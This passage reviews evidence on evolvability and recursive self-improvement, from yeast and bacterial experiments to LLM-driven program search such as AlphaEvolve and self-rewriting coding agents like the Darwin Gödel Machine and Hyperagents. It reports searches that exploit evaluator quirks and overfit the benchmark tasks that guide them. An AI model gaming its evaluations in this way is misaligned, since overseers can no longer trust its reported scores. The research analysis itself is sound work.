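### What sex does for yeast

Neither the bacteria nor the Avida programs could recombine. In a 2016 experiment, biologists evolved six sexual and twelve asexual populations of baker's yeast, each with around 100,000 cells, for about 1,000 generations. The sexual populations, which mated every 90 generations, gained significantly more fitness than the asexual ones. DNA sequences from four populations of each kind explained the difference.

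| | Asexual | Sexual |
|---|---|---|
| New mutations detected | 183 | 167 |
| Mutations that took over their population | 143 (78%) | 27 (16%) |
| Synonymous mutations that took over | 20 of 27 | 0 of 22 |

Synonymous mutations leave the protein unchanged and usually matter little for fitness. In asexual yeast, they took over about as often as other mutations, because mutations in the same genome spread or died out as a group. Some beneficial mutations died out with their group, and some clearly harmful ones spread with theirs, like the hitchhiking zeros on the Royal Road functions. In sexual yeast, recombination separated mutations from their neighbors, so the spread of each one depended more on its own effect on fitness. The biologists found no harmful mutation that took over a sexual population.

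It is unclear how common harmful hitchhiking is. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* cites another study of asexual yeast in which only about 3% of 116 hitchhiking mutations were significantly harmful. It suggests that many others do some harm, but too little to measure individually.

Since mixing genomes helped the yeast, their genetic effects must add up reasonably well, a question the last section left open. Mutations also interacted. One that took over a sexual population was harmful in the ancestor but beneficial in the evolved genome. The experiment didn't test the highest theoretical speeds, because each population started from a single clone and only about seven mutations took over in each sexual population, whereas MacKay's model has selection acting on thousands of positions at once. *Embracing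 Complexity* reports that yeast populations that start with plenty of variation adapt rapidly, mainly by using existing variants.

The value of recombination also depends on how many improvements are available to combine. Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, gave *E. coli* a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that can carry genes between cells. Recombination sped up adaptation, and the effect was about three times as large at a high mutation rate as at a low one, because more beneficial mutations were competing. By analogy, a group of AI agents that finds many improvements in parallel will waste much of its work if it must adopt one agent's whole version and discard the rest.

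### A gene that evolved to mutate

The best experimental case of evolution improving its own source of variation comes from Barnett, Meister and Rainey, in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025). They required lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two forms. One makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of the liquid, and the other does not. Each round ran as follows:

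1. Grow a population from a single colony of one form for three or six days.
2. Spread a sample on a plate and look for colonies of the other form, which must have arisen by mutation.
3. If there is one, use it to start the next round.
4. If there is none, the lineage dies, and a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage takes its place.

Four groups of eight lineages went through this regime. One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, lineages with damaged DNA repair took over, and their mutation rates rose 300- to 350-fold across the whole genome. The fourth group completed 80 switches. Its overall mutation rate stayed the same, but the rate in one gene rose by up to about 10,000-fold.

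When this gene works, the bacteria do not make cellulose. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so an extra copy of a seven-letter sequence near the start shifts the groups that follow and disables the gene. Removing the copy repairs the gene. So does adding two more, because three extra copies make 21 letters, a multiple of three. Each extra copy also makes the cell more likely to slip when it copies its DNA, and so to gain or lose further repeats. With one extra copy, such mutations were about 450 times as frequent as in the ancestor, and with five they were more than 10,000 times as frequent.

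This switch evolved over many mutations, starting with a series of 24 that alternately disabled and restored the gene. Several of the restoring mutations worked by making the cell read the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often as in the ancestor. Heavily read genes mutate more, which made the first duplication of the seven letters more likely. Each mutation in the series spread because it produced the form needed at the time, and the higher mutation rate was a side effect that later helped the lineage survive.

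These mutations still arise whether or not the cell needs them, but past selection has made the most likely mutation one that the lineage will probably need next. This works as a form of memory, and it helps only because the same two demands keep returning.

The benefit was also much smaller than the change in mutation rate. As the new mechanism spread, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch. The flasks held so many cells that a lower mutation rate was often enough, and lineages periodically lost their extra copies. Barnett and colleagues then made the test harder by using populations one-thirtieth the size and allowing only 24 hours per switch. After ten switches, the surviving lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had up to 16.

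Within this one gene, the process resembles recursive self-improvement, because a more mutable sequence more easily becomes even more mutable. But it mainly makes the bacteria better at a single switch. One wider benefit came from additional mutations, some of which raised fitness. In the six-day rounds, they accompanied 21% of switches that used the repeats, compared with 6% of other switches. Early switching probably gave these mutations more time to spread.

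Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived, since it strictly enforced selection on lineages as well as on cells. If survivors had not replaced failed lineages, every group would have died out early. But disease-causing bacteria may face similar conditions, because the immune system repeatedly forces them to change.

### Mutations that move whole parts

Several of these results don't fit the picture of evolution as a series of small changes. The duplication behind citrate use copied a working gene and put the copy next to a working control sequence. An engineer might also reuse working parts this way, but would choose which parts to combine.

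Mobile DNA, sequences that can insert themselves elsewhere in the genome, also makes large changes. One of Lenski's populations had unusually many of these insertions. It was the least fit of the nine at all three time points, and its fitness rose only 2.5% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. Lenski and colleagues suggest that insertions tend to disrupt genes and may leave less room for fine adjustment, but they have not shown that the insertions caused the slow progress.

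Bacteria can also acquire genes from other species, including genes for antibiotic resistance. A lineage can gain in one step a gene that took another lineage a long time to evolve. The observation in the debate with Hanson that species rarely exchange useful genes therefore fits animals much better than bacteria. However, none of these mechanisms favors changes because they will be useful later.

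### What short runs leave open

Laboratory runs provide little evidence of how often rare innovations occur. If citrate use arises by chance at a constant rate, a single occurrence in twelve populations is statistically compatible with a true rate about 40 times lower than the observed rate or more than five times higher. The rate can't really have been constant, though, because the value of the first mutation changed as the bacteria evolved.

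The *E. coli* experiment also leaves out sex, genes from other species and nearly all environmental change, which evolution can work with in nature. Its power law may therefore underestimate how long natural populations can keep improving quickly. An experiment lasting a few years also cannot show how far improvements in evolvability accumulate. Barnett's bacteria evolved one highly mutable gene in three years, but many disease-causing bacteria have numerous such genes, which together let them produce many combinations of traits. These combinations may help even against challenges their ancestors never met.

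## Experiments with language models that propose the changes

In bacteria and in Avida's programs, useful mutations arose by chance. Since about 2023, researchers have built systems that keep evolution's loop of variation, scoring and selection but use a language model to write the variants. These systems show how much evolutionary search gains when the changes draw on some knowledge of the problem.

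### One step of the loop

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any version of the program. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate the process with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. One step runs as follows:

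1. Choose parents: the system draws a program to change from an archive of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration. In the example, the parent's network classifies 86.2% of images correctly and that of another program 79.6%.
2. Build the prompt: it contains the code and scores of these programs, instructions, and sometimes background such as equations or research papers.
3. Generate an edit: the language model writes that the network is too simple, adds three blocks of layers to the existing three, and switches to a training method that limits overfitting.
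4. Run the evaluator: the system trains the new network and scores it. Users can put quick, easy tests first, so that bad programs don't use up the full test.
5. Store the result: the new program and its scores go into the archive, where later steps can draw on them.

The edit in step 3 enlarges the network and changes the training method. A larger network can learn more but overfits more easily, and the new training method counteracts the overfitting. Random mutation would almost never produce both changes together.

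The archive serves as the population. Its design draws on MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each kind, and on island models, in which several populations evolve mostly separately. Both preserve variety, which ordinary selection destroyed on the Royal Road functions.

### From FunSearch to AlphaProof Nexus

Google DeepMind established the approach with FunSearch, which it described in *Nature* in January 2024. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems:

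| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a larger language model | None | Better results |
| Content of the prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, feedback and background |
| Length of a test | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many specialized chips |

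AlphaEvolve thus needs about a thousandth as many samples, probably in large part because its changes are better informed. But each sample from a larger model costs more, so the total cost falls by less than a factor of a thousand.

AlphaEvolve's most prominent result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record for methods of this type, 49, had stood since 1969. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such methods, rather than the method itself. This took 15 mutations, which changed the program's starting values, its optimizer and the quantity it tries to minimize. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% and beat it in about 20%.

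AlphaProof Nexus, a 2026 successor, evolves proofs. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the population consists of proof sketches, files for the proof checker Lean that may still contain gaps. An agent revises a sketch over several rounds using Lean's error messages, and can call a specialized prover to fill individual gaps. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that the system resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. *h1* (2026) reports that on six of the Erdős problems, the full evolutionary version succeeded in about 72% of single attempts and h1, a newer prover, in about 69%.

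Google has also started using teams of agents for similar work. *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork* (Google Research, November 2026) describes teams that work with human experts on mathematics, chemistry and software.

### Feedback into Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve uses language models from Google's Gemini family, and one of the programs it improved helps to train Gemini. This is a direct case of an AI system speeding up the production of its successors, and Google measured the effect.

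| What AlphaEvolve improved | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Routine for multiplying matrices during Gemini's training | 23% faster on average; Gemini's training time down 1% |
| Assignment of jobs to machines in Google's data centers | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Attention routine for running a trained model | 32% faster |

If speeding up a routine by 23% shortens training by 1%, the routine must have taken up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could save no more than that.

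The effect is small by the test Yudkowsky proposed for Intel, which is to take the improved tools away. Without the faster routine, Gemini's training would take about 1% longer. If each Gemini model made the next one 1% quicker to train, training speed would double after about 69 rounds, or some 35 years at two rounds a year. But AlphaEvolve can work on many routines at once, so the gain per round could exceed 1%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback loop takes months.

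AlphaEvolve may matter more for the engineering time it saves. Novikov and colleagues write that optimizing such routines used to take several months of dedicated work and now takes days of automated experiments. (Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement says it used to take weeks.) Faster engineering shortens only part of a round, because Google still has to train the next model.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. The system had also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Google's. The review gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time.

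### What the edits consist of

A system can reach a high final score by inventing a new method or by adjusting the numbers in an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) investigates which of these happened, using records of 121 runs of four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) with five language models. The 16 tasks were six mathematical problems and ten programming-contest problems. Each run had 100 steps, and together the runs produced 10,672 programs.

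A language model labeled every edit with one or more of nine types. Its labels exactly matched a researcher's on 74.5% of a sample of 200 edits.

| Type of edit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes only numbers, such as a step size |
| Local refinement | Adjusts details within an existing routine |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part of the algorithm with a different approach |
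| Composition | Adds a new component beside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Produces the same output at lower cost |
| Bug fix | Corrects a mistake |
| Pruning | Removes a component |
| Refactor | Reorganizes the code without changing its behavior |
| External dependency | Adds or removes a software library |

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits involving a software library as for other edits, 1.61 times as high for efficiency edits and 1.55 times as high for architectural changes. For example, if other edits succeed 20% of the time, these ratios correspond to success rates of about 47%, 29% and 28%.

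Tuning numbers was about 1.3 times as common among the edits that set a new best score in their run as among all edits, so these figures do not show that the systems should stop doing it. The figure for software libraries is based on only 104 edits, and the automatic labels were least reliable for this type of edit. Two thirds of all edits also had more than one label. For instance, one edit that added a library also replaced most of the algorithm, so it is unclear which change improved the score.

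The best program of a run was typically four edits away from the starting program on contest problems and six on mathematical ones. More than 90% of the edits were therefore on other branches, although some programs on those branches may have helped as inspiration in a prompt. By comparison, the traced Avida population took 111 steps to reach EQU. The difference is partly because a language model's edit can change much more than a mutation can. But these runs provide little evidence about the long chains of improvements that recursive self-improvement would need.

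In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines restored something the same lineage had deleted, usually about five steps earlier. The share rose during 118 of 121 runs. In one run, a setting of 0.99992 was replaced by 0.99988, restored, removed and restored again. The paper's abstract describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the 30% also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. Restoring a line can be sensible if deleting it was a mistake, but the pattern suggests that these systems make poor use of their own history, a weakness they share with the (1+1) algorithm.

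Pelleriti and colleagues replayed 36 steps that had each produced a new best program, giving a language model the same prompt ten more times for each step. The new programs nearly always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and they typically reached 76% of its score. The team's conclusion that the gain is broadly reproducible doesn't follow from this, because the comparison uses the whole score and not the improvement over the parent program. If the parent scored 70 and the original 100, a replay that scores 76 has reproduced only a fifth of the gain. In one case, the replays reached 96% of the original score by reverting to something like the parent.

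The team also took 36 programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numbers, using Bayesian optimization, a statistical method that uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. With 24 tests per program, this improved 22 of them. Retuning matched or beat the run's eventual best score for 13 of the 15 programs where the team made that comparison. On one geometry problem, a full run reached 0.521, while retuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. An ordinary numerical method can thus do much of the language model's late work in the mathematical runs as well or better, although it started from programs whose structure came from the earlier steps.

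**Overfitting.** For the contest problems, the team rescored programs on private tests that the search had not used. In 9 of 30 cases, the private score fell although the public one had risen. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. Despite the language model's knowledge, the search still exploited quirks of the evaluator, much as Axelrod's evolved strategies exploited their eight fixed opponents.

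### Comparisons with simple baselines

If a language model already proposes good changes, it may not matter much how a system selects among them. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this with two methods. Independent sampling generates many separate programs with a language model and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates programs in batches, and the prompt for each new batch includes a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. Later programs can therefore build on earlier ones, but the method uses scores only to pick the best program at the end.

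| Task and budget | Elaborate system | Independent sampling equal or better | Sequential sampling equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems, $20 each | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 10 contest problems, 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 10 machine learning competitions, 24 hours each | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem because of the cost, so the result on any one problem could easily change if the run were repeated. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, because sequential sampling was competitive with evolutionary search on all three kinds of task.

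Changing the problem had a larger effect than changing the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that it was easier to optimize and covered more functions, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Expert hints in the prompt also mattered: on a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached the best published bound in all three runs with hints and in one of three without them.

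The researchers also had these methods design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions. Every scaffold the searches selected did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The main cause was noise in the scores. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's score to half a percentage point takes more than 60 repetitions of each question. With the usual three repetitions, this implies a standard deviation of at least 2.2 points. If 50 equally good scaffolds are scored this way, the top scorer will look about five points better than it is. A system that improves itself by picking the best-scoring version can therefore appear to make progress when it is only selecting lucky results.

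Other evidence favors elaborate systems. Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that gives the language model the same starting program every time. That version did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both of Gideoni's baselines reached 438. But ShinkaEvolve, which is also evolutionary, reached only 402, so AlphaEvolve's lead probably owes much to its larger budget and to the way its developers set up the problem, giving each new search program the best arrangement found so far to improve on.

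Other comparisons provide less evidence about simple methods. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems with matched budgets. This suggests that details of the search can matter, but it does not show that any of the three beats plain sampling. Singh (2026) reports that a different system, also named CodeEvolve, achieved an average 15-fold speedup on seven slow functions in a company's software and did better than a single pass by a language model on five of them. Some of that advantage may come simply from making many attempts.

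One could also object that $20 is too little for an elaborate search to show a benefit. Gideoni and colleagues reply that the AlphaProof Nexus team spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and still found that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems.

Together, the results suggest that showing the language model its earlier attempts often helps, especially when a problem needs many successive improvements. The evidence for using elaborate rules to choose those attempts is much weaker.

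### Which of evolution's handicaps remain

Language models remove the restriction to small, random changes. A single edit can replace the core of an algorithm and adjust the parts that depend on it. In AlphaProof Nexus, an agent can also repair a broken sketch over several rounds before selection, so the broken versions in between don't have to survive selection. The system can therefore cross some fitness valleys that would stop mutation. Most edits in Pelleriti's runs had more than one label, but the most frequent label was a change of numbers, so these systems often make quite modest changes.

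Recombination no longer has to be blind either, because a model given several programs in its prompt can take a component from one and adapt it to fit another. How often this happens is less clear, because Pelleriti's nine types don't separate borrowed components from newly written ones.

These systems still depend on trial and error with whole programs. Error messages and detailed results can help the model diagnose a fault, but the final test is usually how well the complete program scores. Progress is therefore slow when each test takes a lot of computing. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test one program, and at that rate a thousand programs would take 100,000 hours.

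The improver also stays mostly fixed, since the language model normally doesn't change during a run. AlphaEvolve can evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts, and its results on matrix multiplication were worse without this feature. EvoX goes further and revises its search strategy during the run. But none of its eight scored runs improved on the starting program in the private contest tests, though eight runs is a small sample.

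Retraining the language model would change a more important part of the improver. Novikov and colleagues propose training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve discovers, which could make them better at proposing edits. The faster matrix routine makes the models cheaper to train, but it could improve them only if Google spent the savings on more training.

People still make many of the most important choices. In Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer supplies the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. In the earlier equations, the people who formulate the problem are part of the improver φ, and the 20-fold larger gain on the inequality came from their contribution.

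An AI system could take over some of this work. Both formulations of the inequality give bounds on the same quantity, so a program could compare them automatically. Automatic comparison is harder when the goal is better AI research, because a new measure of progress may be easier to satisfy but not measure the same thing as the old one.

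## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs for its users. A coding agent's scaffold is also a program, so a language model that can edit code can edit the scaffold it works in. If the edit makes the agent better at programming, its next edit may be better too. Since 2025, researchers have built several agents that do this, and experiments with them are the most direct evidence of whether this kind of self-improvement speeds up.

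### From proof to testing

The theoretical model for these agents is the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts, one that solves problems and one that searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and the utility it should maximize, such as the total reward it expects over the rest of its life. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that they would yield more utility than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

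Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its code only if it can prove that doing so will earn more reward than keeping the current code and continuing to search, which might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore concludes that the machine cannot get stuck on a local peak. It would also cross a fitness valley, accepting a change that lowers its reward for a while, if it could prove that its total reward would be higher.

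A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Whatever axioms it uses, some true statements will have no proof, and a real machine also has limited time to search. Agents built on language models face a more basic practical obstacle, because nobody has axioms that would settle whether a given change helps. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Trying the tool on real tasks gives a rough answer.

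### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with testing and keeps an archive of past agents. It works as follows:

1. Start: the first agent consists of a fixed language model and two tools. One runs commands. The other edits files, but can only show or replace a whole file at a time.
2. Choose a parent: the system draws an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few working offspring.
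3. Diagnose: a second language model reads the log of a task the parent failed, along with the tests that the solution should have passed, and proposes one general improvement.
4. Rewrite: the parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
5. Test: the child attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well enough.
6. Store: the child joins the archive if it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

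In step 2, an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent with a score of 50% and four children has a weight of 0.10, while one with a score of 30% and no children has a weight of 0.12. A weaker agent with no children can therefore be slightly more likely to be chosen as a parent than a stronger one with several.

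Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, so nearly a third of the gain did not carry over. The useful changes included viewing a file by line numbers, replacing a short piece of text instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

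The team also ran versions of the system with one part missing.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The original agent, kept unchanged as the improver, could produce about 60% of the gain by editing its descendants. The archive of earlier agents mattered more than changes to the improver. Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one bad edit damaged everything that came after. Always picking the best agent reduced the gain about as much as freezing the improver did. The final agent on SWE-bench descended from two agents that had scored below their own parents, and a search that always picked the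 best would probably have abandoned that line.

The improver seems to have become more reliable. In the full system, 51.3% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made all the edits. But the figure was also only 32.5% in the version without an archive, even though its improver was free to change, so it also depends on the quality of the parents.

The evolved scaffolds also improved the scores of other language models, but by very different amounts. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. On Polyglot, the scaffold that had evolved with o3-mini added only 1.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These small gains suggest that much of o3-mini's improvement on Polyglot came from working around that model's weaknesses, although Zhang and colleagues treat both results as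 evidence that the improvements generalize.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can change how it edits code but not how it decides what to edit, because the diagnosis step is outside the code it can edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The archive and the testing work as they do in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

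This also lets the method work on tasks other than coding. An agent that gets better at fixing bugs will probably get better at rewriting itself, but one that gets better at judging research papers may not. When the task was to predict whether conferences had accepted a paper, hyperagents' median accuracy on new papers over five runs rose from 0% to 71%, while the median for a version with a fixed meta agent stayed at 0%. The starting score of zero exaggerates the progress, because part of the gain came from correcting the format of the original agent's answers.

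The researchers then tested the improver, called the meta agent, separately. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 attempts to build an agent for an unfamiliar task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

| Part inherited from the earlier runs | Median gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points |
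| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is close to the test described at the start, in which two improvers receive the same starting system and budget. The evolved improver was clearly better. Unlike the (1+1) algorithm, it kept a record of earlier versions. Among other things, it had written a tool for tracking scores and a memory in which it noted which versions did best and why an earlier fix had gone too far.

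But the head start did not last. When the researchers let all parts keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that began with inherited hyperagents reached 64% and runs that began with the original one reached 61%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The inherited improver mainly saved time. It had reached 63% within 50 attempts in the earlier test, so four times as many rounds, with further changes to the improver, added about one point. Starting from a good human-designed grader, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

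### The Mendel Gödel Machine

In August 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, turned to the evidence behind each edit. Earlier systems typically showed the agent one failure at a time, although their archives held records of many agents attempting many tasks. The new system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents for further development by how well their descendants do, and has three ways of producing an edit:

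- Clonal mutation: the agent reads the record of one task it failed and changes its code to avoid similar failures.
- Reaction-norm mutation: the agent compares its records from different tasks, at least one of them a failure, and looks for a recurring weakness. (In biology, a reaction norm is the range of outcomes one genotype produces in different environments.)
- Cross-lineage hybridization: the agent compares its own failed attempt with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage.

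Hybridization combines two lineages, as crossover does, but relies much less on chance. The system picks a task that at least one of the two agents failed. If the other agent solved it, the failing agent reads what the successful one did, works out which behavior made the difference, and writes its own version to fit its own program, without receiving any of the other agent's code. For instance, if the successful agent ran the tests before submitting its answer, the failing agent might add a testing step.

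Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a model that resembles OneMax. A scaffold has L features, each of them right or wrong. Every task needs k of these features, and the agent solves it only if all k are right. With d wrong features in total, the chance of solving a random task is

((L − d) / L)ᵏ.

An edit targets one of the features suspected of being wrong and, if that feature is wrong, repairs it with probability s. The chance that the edit fixes something is therefore s times the share of suspected features that are wrong.

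Suppose a task needs five features, one of them is wrong, and an edit to the wrong one succeeds with probability s. After a single failure, any of the five could be at fault, so an edit to one picked at random succeeds with probability s/5. If a second failure has the same cause and the two tasks have only two features in common, the fault must be in one of those two, and the probability is s/2. If an agent from another lineage solved the first task, all five of its features must be right. In the ideal case, the failing agent can then rule out every feature the two agents share, which leaves only the faulty one, and the probability rises to s.

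In proving that both comparisons work better than looking at single failures, the team assumes that the comparisons are sound. Two failures with different causes may have only correct features in common, in which case comparing them leads the agent away from both faults. The simulations cannot show how often this happens, because the team sets the advantage of the comparisons in advance. When that advantage is set to zero, the Mendel Gödel Machine does about as well as its predecessor.

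The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small language model, and gave both systems 200 test runs and 24 edits. The first two rows of the table show scores on the tasks that guided the search. The other rows show the finished agents' scores on other tasks.

| Test | Original agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, 60-task subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
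| SWE-bench Verified, 60-task subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after the Polyglot search | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after the Polyglot search | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

The evolved agent scored 93.3% on the full Polyglot benchmark of 225 tasks, so this gain was not specific to the subset. The improvements also carried over to another model, with the same scaffold reaching 96.9% when DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced Qwen.

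It is much less clear that they came from the new operators. The team removed each comparison in turn and repeated the Polyglot search.

| Kinds of edit available | Polyglot, 60-task subset |
|---|---|
| Single failures only (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 77.9% |
| Single failures and comparisons across tasks | 74.6% |
| Single failures and comparisons across lineages | 79.7% |
| All three | 93.2% |

According to the model, either comparison alone should beat single failures. In the experiment, one solved one or two fewer tasks than single failures and the other one or two more, while the two together solved about nine more. The operators may reinforce each other in a way that the additive model leaves out. Luck is at least as plausible an explanation, since one good edit among 24 can decide a run, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs. The Mendel Gödel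 Machine also preferentially tests agents on tasks that some agent has already failed, which could account for part of its lead over the older system.

### Searching without benchmark scores

All these systems use most of their resources for testing and risk fitting the tests too closely. Two later systems leave benchmark tasks out of the search.

In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), agents learn from the experience of editing themselves. In each round, an agent receives a copy of its own code and the records of earlier rounds, including failed commands and clumsy workarounds. It searches these records for evidence of a limitation and changes the copy, which carries out the next round. Two lineages did this for ten generations while reading each other's records. The researchers ran the benchmarks only after the search ended.

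The two final agents had a higher average score than the original agent in all six combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, where one lineage rose from 43.8% to 55.1% and the other reached only 44.9%. With DeepSeek models, the whole search cost $4.03, about half as much as two searches that used test scores, and its results were competitive.

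With GPT models, the early generations added general tools, such as ones for replacing an exact piece of text or viewing part of a file. From the sixth generation on, most changes concerned a tool for reading the records of earlier self-edits, including filters, output limits and links between commands and their results. The final agents did not use that tool on any of the 269 benchmark tasks. Without a score to guide it, the search drifted toward improving self-editing, the work it was doing. This drift would be desirable in an improver if the better tool led to better edits.

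*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., November 2026) presents a method called Explore-then-Integrate. The agent reads its own code, proposes seven improvements and implements each one in a separate copy of itself. It then inspects the copies that pass basic checks, decides which changes are compatible, and writes a new version that contains them. The new version replaces the old one if it runs correctly. Nobody measures whether the new version solves more tasks until the search is over.

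| Average of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
| Explore-then-Integrate | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |

The two older systems used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. They gained 27 to 28 points on those tasks and almost nothing on the other benchmarks. Much of their apparent self-improvement was therefore adaptation to those 60 tasks. When Ren and colleagues changed their method to keep the highest-scoring of the seven copies, its score in a single run rose to 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but fell to 70.0% and 62.0% on the other two benchmarks.

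The method still needs some selection. When the researchers removed the checks that each new version runs correctly, the final agents did worse than the original on all three benchmarks. With the checks in place, a language model's judgment of code can apparently replace test scores, at least for a while. The model probably learned this judgment in training, from what people have written about building such agents. But in one run the team examined closely, two of the five accepted versions scored lower than the ones they replaced.

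The same run also shows how separate improvements combine. The original agent solved 60.0% of the tasks. Of the seven copies in the first successful round, six solved between 76.7% and 83.3%, and one was broken. The version that combined their changes solved 81.7%. The gains did not add up, since six gains of at least 16 points each would have taken the score past 100%. The changes seem to have fixed the same few problems in different ways, so a lineage that found one of them had little to gain from the rest.

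### Whether later rounds gain more

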